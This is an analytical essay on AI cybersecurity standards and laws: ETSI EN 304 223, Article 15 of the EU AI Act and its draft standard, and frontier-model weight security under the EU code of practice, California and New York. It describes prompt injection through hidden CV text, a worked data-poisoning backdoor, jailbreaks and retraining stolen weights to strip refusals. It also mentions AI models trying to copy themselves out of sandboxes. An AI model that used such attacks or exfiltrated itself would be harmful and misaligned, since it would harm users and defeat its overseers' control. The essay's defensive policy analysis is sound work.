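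Developers and operators "shall analyse threats", but the sentence that names poisoning, inversion and membership inference together is only a recommendation that their threat modelling "should" address these attacks. A company that considered only stolen passwords and unpatched servers could therefore argue that it had met the requirement. An auditor might reply that analysing the threats to an AI system has to include the ones specific to AI. The auditor's reading seems better, but changing "should" to "shall" would have settled the matter.

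Prompt injection is a more surprising gap, since it ranks first in OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models. ETSI mentions the indirect form in the introduction as a reason why AI needs its own standard, but no provision refers to it. Least privilege helps when an attacker tries to make an email assistant forward private messages, but not when a CV contains hidden instructions for a recruiter's scoring tool, because the attacker wants only a higher score and the tool is meant to give scores. The most relevant requirement in that case is the duty to warn. A developer that cannot prevent prompt injection has to inform the recruiter's firm, which can then have a person read the CVs.

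The broadest requirement is that developers and operators ensure their systems are designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". "Withstand" probably has to mean that the system survives an attack without serious harm. No developer of a language model application could ensure that every attack fails, and another provision states that AI systems will retain a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied its controls.

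Only one provision mentions model weights. It calls for developers to put proportionate protections in place where weights or training data "could be confidential". The condition sensibly exempts a developer that publishes its weights. But the same provision applies to a start-up with a small classifier and to a company whose frontier model would interest a foreign intelligence service, and ETSI doesn't explain what the protections should be proportionate to. The G7's code of conduct is more specific about protections and includes an insider threat detection programme. The ETSI provision covers only developers, so an operator that keeps a licensed copy of a model on its own servers falls under the general duty to secure assets instead.

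### Cost as a reason to do less

Operators may weigh "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls for the risks they have found. The provision uses the word "shall", but each operator decides for itself how much the provision requires.

Some allowance for cost is unavoidable, because no organisation can afford every available control, and a small shop whose chatbot tracks parcels shouldn't have to spend as much as a hospital. Organisations make the same calculation when they manage conventional cybersecurity risks. However, the operator's tolerance for risk counts even when the losses would fall on someone else. If an attacker extracts residents' personal details from a local council's planning chatbot, the residents bear much of the harm, but the standard does not take into account how much risk they would have accepted. Data protection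 law may protect them, but it is a separate obligation.

### The implementation guide

Many respondents to the British consultation wanted to know how to apply the code. The government commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of risks for language model applications. ETSI published its version in May 2025 as a technical report, TR 104 128. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is 74 pages long, against 16 for the standard, and goes through the provisions one at a time. For each it describes the related threats and gives example measures for four situations:

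- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's language model, through an API
- a software company that trains an openly available model further to detect fraudulent payments
- a technology company that develops a large model for text, audio and images and sells access to it
- a small organisation that develops an open-access language model, for instance for legal work

The examples are more useful where the situations differ. Staff training for the chatbot covers the OWASP list, confidential information and overreliance on the model's answers, while training for the fraud detector covers poisoning, evasion, extraction and inversion. The guide is less detailed elsewhere. Under the next provision, on role-specific training, three of the four entries for the first measure refer the reader back to the chatbot.

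The guide's list of threats fills most of the gaps in the standard's list. It includes prompt injection, backdoors, model theft, denial of service and "excessive agency", in which a system can take actions beyond its intended scope. However, the guide contains no requirements, and readers can meet the standard's provisions in other ways. A developer that ignores prompt injection may therefore still conform to EN 304 223.

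In the guide, ETSI defines "regularly" as anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones. ETSI leaves the misuse of AI systems out of scope, although it lists controls from the guide that could help reduce it. The guide also does not cover how to verify conformity with each provision.

### Proof of conformity and uptake in 2026

In the introduction to EN 304 223, ETSI describes a separate document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. TS 104 216 was still in development after the standard came out, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK. ETSI's magazine article of May 2026 covers the standard, the guide and several related documents but mentions neither TS 104 216 nor any certified product.

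EN 304 223 does not seem to have a recognised certification scheme yet. A supplier can declare that it conforms, and a customer can check some of the claim directly by asking for the hashes, the disclosure policy or the record of training data. For claims that a system can "withstand" attacks or has "proportionate" protections, the customer would have to trust the supplier or hire a tester. Testers may apply different criteria until ETSI settles a common method.

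The clearest signs of uptake in 2026 come from public bodies. Besides the national adoptions, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre based its guidelines for government departments mainly on the standard. techUK reported that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had set out to promote it to industry. ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to the AI Act, NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, and Singapore's guidelines, so that a company already following one of these can see which requirements it still has to meet. None of this is evidence that developers have changed their practice.

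In June 2026 ETSI extended the series with TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms on which models are trained and run (SecurityWorldMarket, *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms*, 2026). In January it had announced a report that would apply the 13 principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary (ETSI, 2026). That report would be a natural place for a requirement on prompt injection, but the announcement lists deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, most of which concern a model's output rather than attacks on the model.

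## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

From 2 December 2027, anyone who sells AI software for screening job applicants in the EU will be legally required to protect it against data poisoning, evasion and other AI-specific attacks. This requirement comes from Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which will bind every provider of a high-risk AI system, whereas EN 304 223 binds only organisations that claim to follow it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is such a product itself, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places CV screening and credit assessment on that list. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

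Article 15(5) is three sentences long, and the standard meant to explain it was still a 55-page draft in early December 2026.

### Three sentences of law

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces all five paragraphs of the article. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, such as a classifier misreading a muddy road sign, and paragraph 5 covers attacks, such as a sticker designed to fool the classifier. Machine learning researchers often treat the two subjects as one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes robustness research as the study of unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an attacker caused them. Nannini and colleagues cite the cybersecurity duty as 15(4), its number in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but 15(4) of the Act itself contains rules on backup plans and feedback loops.

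The first sentence of paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. This wording fits an intruder with a stolen password better than it fits most AI-specific attackers, such as an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, because they have permission to use the system. "Unauthorised" must therefore mean without permission to change the system's behaviour, since otherwise the article's later reference to adversarial examples would cover little. The wording less clearly covers an employee of the provider who poisons the training data, because an employee is not obviously a third party.

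Stealing a copy of a model doesn't alter its use, outputs or performance, yet the third sentence includes confidentiality attacks. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and also covers attackers who compromise AI systems' "security properties" (quoted from *Recital 76*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage). The draft standard avoids the problem by taking its definition of cybersecurity from the recital.

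The second sentence requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. EN 304 223 lets an operator weigh the cost of controls against its own tolerance for risk, but Article 15 doesn't mention the provider's budget. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so harm to job applicants should count as well as harm to the company.

The third sentence requires solutions to AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five dangers: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. The article doesn't define model flaws, which are weaknesses rather than attacks. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but hidden text in a CV is arguably an input designed to make the model err, and so an adversarial example.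 It omits attacks that slow a system down or run up its computing bill. "Shall include" suggests that the list is a minimum, so a provider could not safely ignore a serious threat just because it is not listed.

"Where appropriate" sensibly lets providers skip measures that don't apply to their systems, such as checking incoming training data for a model that never learns from new data after delivery. It also gives them a good deal of discretion. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, and an authority may review the reasoning only later, if at all.

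Article 15 gives buyers little help in comparing the cybersecurity of AI systems. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the article has no explicit equivalent for cybersecurity. A firm choosing between two CV-scoring tools could compare their declared accuracy but not their resistance to attack.

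### How the draft standard turns the list into a procedure

The standard is the work of CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that the EU recognises besides ETSI. Their draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is better known by its number, prEN 18282. According to the work proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, it answers item 8 of the Commission's request for AI standards. The scope repeats the third sentence of Article 15(5) almost word for word, and the main clauses set out an order of work:

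1. The provider describes the system's circumstances: what it is for, where it runs and which assets need protection. A compulsory annex covers AI-specific assets.
2. It identifies vulnerabilities that are specific to AI.
3. It identifies the threats that could exploit them.
4. It determines which risks matter and which it will accept.
5. It selects and implements measures.
6. It tests the system, and repeats the tests at certain points in the life cycle.
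7. It documents each of these steps, and writes instructions for the people who will use the system.

The first four steps partly define what "appropriate" means. A provider that leaves out a measure against model extraction should be able to point to the step where it judged the risk to be small.

The table shows how the draft treats each danger and the pages where the relevant measures appear. The danger in the last row is not on the law's list.

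| Danger | What the draft's definitions add to Article 15(5) | Pages | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data that the system retrieves while running, as well as training data | 24–26 | Poisoning resistance |
| Model poisoning | Changes to the weights, architecture or training process | 26–28 | Poisoning resistance, presumably |
| Evasion | Any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs | 29–31 | Adversarial testing |
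| Confidentiality attacks | Inversion, membership inference, model theft and leaks of hidden instructions | 31–33 | Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | A definition, covering weaknesses in design, configuration or implementation | 34–35 | Exploitation testing |
| Threats to generative AI | Direct and indirect prompt injection | 35–36 | None by name |

CEN-CENELEC adapted some of the definitions in prEN 18282, including those of data poisoning and model theft, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard that gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, OWASP contributed 70 pages to each of the two drafts, which is more than the length of prEN 18282. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27090 should find much of prEN 18282 familiar, but following ISO/IEC 27090 alone won't give it a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

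The draft's definition of model theft includes copying a model "through direct access". Unlike EN 304 223, the draft therefore explicitly names the theft of weights, which it classes as a confidentiality attack. However, a note to the definition of confidentiality attacks describes them as exploiting "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which doesn't describe an intruder copying a file. CEN-CENELEC will need to change either the classification or the note.

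### Data poisoning, step by step

Suppose a company sells a CV-scoring tool and retrains it every month on its customers' ratings of past applicants. A dishonest recruitment agency with access to one customer's account gives top ratings to every CV that contains a certain unusual phrase. If the model learns to associate the phrase with good candidates, the agency has a backdoor and can put the phrase into the CVs of the people it represents.

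Under the draft's procedure, the provider first records the relevant circumstances. The tool learns from outsiders' ratings. The assets include these ratings, the model's weights and the rating page. The vulnerability is that every rating influences the model equally. The threat is a person with a legitimate account and a reason to cheat.

The provider then has to decide how much the risk matters. The draft defines cybersecurity risk as potential "loss or disruption" from an incident, and a note refers to harm "to an organization". A provider that read only the definition could underestimate the risk, because the people who lose most from this attack are honest applicants who don't get an interview. The introduction does mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the results of the assessment are meant to feed into the system's overall risk management, which ought to take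 the applicants into account.

The clause on data poisoning has a heading for each of the law's five verbs. A provider could fill them in like this:

- Prevent: it limits who can submit ratings and records which account each rating came from.
- Detect: it looks for accounts whose ratings differ sharply from everyone else's. The draft's definition of detection includes the analysis of "data characteristics" and can apply during training or operation.
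- Respond: it suspends the agency's access and postpones the next retraining.
- Resolve: it deletes the bad ratings and retrains from an earlier version of the model. This only works if it kept one.
- Control: it caps the share of training data that any one account can supply. The draft defines a control as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of attacks over time, for example by making them less likely to recur.

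To test poisoning resistance, the provider could plant a harmless phrase in a copy of the data and count how many false ratings it takes to change the scores. Deciding whether the result is good enough is harder. According to its scope, the draft standard provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but the clause on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as four other headings and can't be more than a few lines long. Providers probably have to set their own thresholds, in which case two companies could get the same test result and only one of them would pass.

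Finally, the provider writes all of this down, along with instructions for use, which in this case might warn customers not to let outside agencies rate applicants.

### One short clause on generative AI

The draft standard's measures against the five threats listed in Article 15 take up about eleven pages, with 26 subheadings. Its clause on threats to generative AI, "including LLMs", is at most about a page long and has no subheadings.

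The short clause may be less of a gap than it appears, because the longer clauses also apply to language models, which attackers can poison or extract like any other model. The short clause only has to add what is different about language models. The draft also carefully defines direct and indirect prompt injection and notes how they differ, whereas EN 304 223 mentions prompt injection only in its introduction.

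The draft standard has two pages on data poisoning and a page or less on prompt injection. For a provider that builds its CV-scoring tool on another company's language model, much of the data poisoning happens outside its control, while any applicant could attempt prompt injection by hiding instructions in a CV. None of the draft's tests has prompt injection in its title, so the provider would have to cover it under adversarial testing or red teaming. The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", which doesn't describe a hidden paragraph of instructions very well.

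The law is probably the main reason for this. Its list suits systems that classify images or score applications, and a harmonised standard has to follow the requirements it supports. Another reason is that, according to Nannini and colleagues, the main lists of attacks on AI agents came out too late for the drafters to use. They reviewed the working documents of January 2026, which they note already flagged open-ended code execution as a risk, and the May draft may cover slightly more of these attacks. They read Article 15 as requiring an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the generative model, which is much the same as David C's advice to restrict a language model with ordinary software.

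### Conventional cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act

The draft deliberately excludes conventional cybersecurity, according to the project description from DIN, the German standards body. The draft's introduction gives the reason that existing standards and established practices already cover the underlying infrastructure. Repeating rules on passwords and patches would have made the standard longer and might have contradicted standards that companies already follow. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a broader approach in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a review it carried out while the Act was still a proposal. The review considered both the traditional properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability and the wider trustworthiness of AI.

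The exclusion doesn't change the law. Article 15(5) refers to "system vulnerabilities" of any kind, and Recital 76 includes attacks on the underlying infrastructure, which providers should take into account "as appropriate" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company could follow the standard and still break the law by leaving a default password on the server that holds its model. The draft also names theft of the model's weights, but the usual defences against it, encryption and access control, are out of scope.

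For many products, the Cyber Resilience Act will supply the missing part. This 2024 EU law covers products with digital elements, including software sold on its own. It requires secure default settings, access control, security updates and protection against denial-of-service attacks, among other things. Its main duties are due to start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses.

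A CV-scoring program that customers install on their own computers falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, as long as its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider therefore doesn't have to prove twice that its access controls work, but it still has to cover poisoning and evasion, because Article 15 requires protection against them.

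The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote services mainly where a product depends on them, so it may not apply to a tool that customers use only through a website. The tool's provider must still secure its servers under Article 15, but may have no harmonised standard to follow for this. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists the main European AI standards in preparation, and none of them is about conventional cybersecurity. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are only beginning to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026.

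### The postponement, and what followed the enquiry

The EU has delayed the date from which Article 15 applies. High-risk systems originally had a transition period of two or three years from August 2024, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, about 16 months later than before, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than before.

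Late standards were one of the reasons. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. prEN 18282 did not reach public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, until May 2026. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. He thinks these disputes reflect a conflict between finishing on time and getting the technical content right.

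The deadline for comments varied by country. It was 15 July 2026 in Germany, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and 30 July in Denmark, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced the result by early December. In October, the European Parliament's briefing still listed every AI Act standard except the one on quality management as under development. A catalogue entry for the draft from CEN-CENELEC gave 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

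That forecast looks plausible. The quality management standard finished its enquiry in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear in January 2027 and could give a presumption of compliance from about April. Providers of the listed high-risk systems would then have about eight months to apply it, which is a short time for a company that has to start recording where its training data came from.

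The comments may not change the first edition much. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure that lets the two bodies skip the formal vote if an enquiry has a positive result, and leave the comments for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts, and the cybersecurity draft is probably one of them. If so, anyone who asked in July for a fuller clause on prompt injection may have to wait for the second edition.

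This partly answers one of the criticisms in *The risk of unreliable standards*. According to that article, the Act's cybersecurity requirements lack detail, experts such as ENISA have only an advisory role, stakeholders don't get to discuss the standards, and there is no plan to update them. There is now a plan for updates, and outsiders such as OWASP have contributed a good deal. The complaint about openness is harder to dismiss. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft, and the free sample stops before the requirements. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

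### Can anyone comply?

A more basic objection is that Article 15(5) names attacks, such as evasion, that nobody can reliably stop. If "resilient" means immune to these attacks, every provider of a high-risk system will be breaking the law from the first day, and the authorities could choose whom to punish.

The Joint Research Centre replied to this in 2023, before the Act was final, with a set of guiding principles. The law regulates AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. The provider should assess the security risks of the whole system, then combine conventional and AI-specific controls to reduce them. A system can therefore comply even if its model remains vulnerable. The centre admitted that some systems built on newer techniques may be unable to comply until better controls exist.

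CEN-CENELEC's draft similarly states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that its measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. It also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. Providers need this flexibility because the techniques aren't equally mature for every kind of system. For instance, a company that fine-tunes someone else's closed model can't inspect the original training data, but it can test how the model behaves and limit what it is allowed to do.

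The whole-system approach works fairly well for CV scoring. The provider can remove invisible text before the model reads a CV, and a recruiter can read the highest-scoring applications before inviting anyone. An applicant then gains much less by fooling the model, although the model is no harder to fool. The approach helps less in a camera system that searches crowds for wanted people. Someone who evades recognition with patterned glasses produces no alert, so a police officer has nothing to check.

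I think the Joint Research Centre's reading is right, because the other readings would mean banning most high-risk AI or ignoring the clause. But it works only if authorities are willing to reject a justification. If a provider can write that no defence was reasonably attainable and then sell the system anyway, Article 15(5) only requires record-keeping. The justification should have to show that the alternative measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and if none does, the provider shouldn't sell the system for that use.

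## Rules against the theft of frontier models in the EU, California and New York

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act protects high-risk systems against people who want to change what they do. Article 55 sets a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice turns this duty mainly into measures against theft. California has had a law on frontier models since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws also specifically cover model weights, but they require developers to publish their security practices and follow them, without setting a minimum level of security.

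### Why the weights come first

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers controls how everyone else uses the model. It can filter inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests and sell access only to vetted customers. If a user finds a jailbreak, the company can close the account and adjust the filters the same day. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere bypasses the filters and vetting, and can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. The company cannot recall the copy, patch it or see what anyone does with it.

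The California and New York laws both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could create such a risk by giving expert help with a biological weapon, for example. "Storage" of a model can also create one, so a developer can create a catastrophic risk before it has sold anything.

A stolen frontier model is probably more useful to a government than to a criminal group, because running it takes expensive hardware that a government probably already owns and a criminal group may have to rent. Protecting the weights also doesn't stop attacks that don't require a copy of the model, such as hidden text in a CV that manipulates a recruiter's scoring tool.

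### Article 55 and the security commitment

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate". A recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures.

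The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how providers can comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant chapter, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it has to show compliance in some other way. The experts assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

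In Commitment 6, on security, signatories promise enough protection to keep the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft acceptable. This is narrower than the recital. The code's main provision on jailbreaks is in Commitment 5, on safety, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

The commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a company that withdraws an old model from sale still has to protect it. The only exemption is for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief could get the better model for free. But the code gives no method for comparing capabilities, and a model that is weaker in general may be stronger at a particular task, such as designing proteins. The safer reading is that the exemption applies only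 if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters for systemic risk.

### The attackers a provider must plan for

Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must take account of what the signatory's models can do now and what it expects them to do later, and it must cover three groups of attackers.

The first is "non-state external threats". The glossary describes an operation by the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

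The second group is insiders, including senior management, disgruntled employees, industrial spies hired as staff, and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. It also covers accidental leaks. The third group is "other expected threat actors", which the code does not define.

The description of the first group closely follows a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, each named for the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably keep out.

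| Level | Strongest attackers the system can probably stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
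| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The code's compulsory minimum is roughly RAND's level 3, with amounts in euros instead of dollars, though the code does not require any level by number. It cites RAND's report once, as an example of guidance that providers can compare their own measures against.

The code does not say clearly whether a provider must also plan for foreign intelligence services. A company that trains one of the world's best models could hardly claim that no government would want it, so states ought to count as "expected". But the provider makes that judgement itself, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the reasoning only in the provider's report. There is a fair case for keeping states out of the minimum, because RAND thought level 5 would take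 years of further work to reach, so nobody could have met a rule that demanded it straight away. Leaving out level 4 is harder to defend, since the models the code covers are the ones a state agency would most want to steal.

The minimum may also become more demanding without anyone amending it, because it defines attackers by how many people, how much time and how much money they have. Ten people with good AI tools can do more in a few months than ten people could when the experts wrote the definition.

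### What the annex requires

Appendix 4 of the code pairs each security objective with a measure. A provider whose computers are set up differently, for instance, may use another measure if it achieves the same objective and the provider justifies it to the AI Office. Providers may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. The measures fall into five groups.

- **General security.** The provider uses multi-factor authentication, filters email for phishing, sets rules for portable drives and installs updates regularly. All of this is conventional cybersecurity.
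- **Stored weights.** The provider keeps a register of every device that holds a copy, and an alert goes off if someone copies the weights to a device outside its management. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, keeps the keys in a tamper-resistant chip, and decrypts the weights only into memory that doesn't retain them. Where appropriate it uses confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a program is working on it. Only staff who need to be there may enter the data centre.
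- **Access interfaces.** The provider authorises each person and program that can reach the weights, and checks the list at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools review the software involved, and the provider limits how much data can flow out.
- **Insiders.** People who could get access to the weights, or to the systems that control access, undergo background checks. The provider trains staff to recognise insider threats, runs models in sandboxes (closed-off environments) so that they can't copy themselves out, and checks training data for signs of tampering.
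- **Assurance.** The provider has testers attack its networks and buildings, pays outsiders who find flaws in its public-facing systems, tests the integrity of its personnel and employs a team to respond to alerts.

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief would need about 23 days to copy it through an interface capped at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Ordinary text answers are tiny, so the cap need not inconvenience legitimate users.

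An inspector could check most of these measures, but would find it hard to check the "proportionate protections" that ETSI requires for confidential weights. The code is weakest on outside assurance, because it calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company with poor security may well overrate its own expertise. If an outside review takes place, the provider includes any available report in its submission to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

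The annex covers AI-specific attacks in much less detail. Its only measure against data poisoning is the check on training data, which it lists under insiders, although outsiders can also poison web data. It does not mention prompt injection or model extraction. Limits on outgoing data would slow someone copying the model file but would do little against extraction, because the model's answers contain little data.

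By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report with its Security Goal, all its security measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal. It may redact only what national security laws require it to. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Keeping the details of a security system secret is sensible, but customers and rival developers can't tell from what is published whether a company prepared for an attack by ten criminals or by a state.

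### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies in full to "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company.

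"Unreleased" weights are probably those the developer hasn't published, rather than only those of models not yet on sale, because a company that sells access to a model still has good reason to protect its weights. The code of practice avoids this ambiguity because its security commitment applies until the weights are public or deleted.

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) summarises this item as describing how the company "implements" such practices. The statute uses a weaker verb, "approaches", which a developer could perhaps satisfy with a few general paragraphs. But the promises a large developer makes in its framework are binding, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks them. Materially false statements about compliance are also punishable.

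SB 53 therefore gives developers an incentive to promise little. A developer breaks the law if it commits to RAND's fourth security level and falls slightly short, but not if it promises only passwords and encryption and keeps that promise. Publishing the frameworks may encourage stronger commitments, since customers and journalists can compare them. The comparison will be rough, however, because developers can redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

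New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for requiring "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, which would give the public some recourse against a company that failed to provide them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an early text in which unauthorised access to the weights was enough to make an incident reportable, and penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation.

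Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed all of that. They align the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrites the act, uses the same words about weights as SB 53. The sentence introducing them is slightly different and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the subject. This wording is harder to satisfy with a statement of general attitude, but it still sets no minimum level of protection.

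| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Security measures for weights | A list, with substitutes allowed | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Who sees the details | The AI Office | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions |
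| Report of stolen weights | Within 5 days | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The condition on reporting matters more than the deadlines. In both states, a developer that discovers the theft of its best model doesn't have to tell the authorities until the theft has led to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. By then the government has lost time it could have used to trace the copy or warn likely victims. A rule requiring developers to report only confirmed copying of the weights would have avoided much of this delay. It would also have kept companies from flooding a small office with reports of every suspicious login, which is a plausible reason for the current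 condition.

A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, far more than California or New York could impose for a single violation.

Each state's law has a provision the other lacks. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that their company has broken the law, so a security engineer could reveal that the published safeguards don't exist. New York sets up an office, funded by large developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The office could require more information about weight security than the act does, but its rules would have to stay within the purposes of a transparency law.

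Three US federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would add no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would impose government safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies, though mostly only after 18 months.

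### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. On that date, which the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect, the AI Office gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also lists the powers to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order corrective measures. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the office about that model's cybersecurity, and people who work with AI providers can report confidentially through a separate channel.

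The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready, and either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters another way.

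The office can use written questions to establish whether a company keeps a register of its weights, but it needs specialists on site to check that the register is complete. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting thought it had too few of these specialists. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and better pay to attract them.

### An intrusion by the developer's own models

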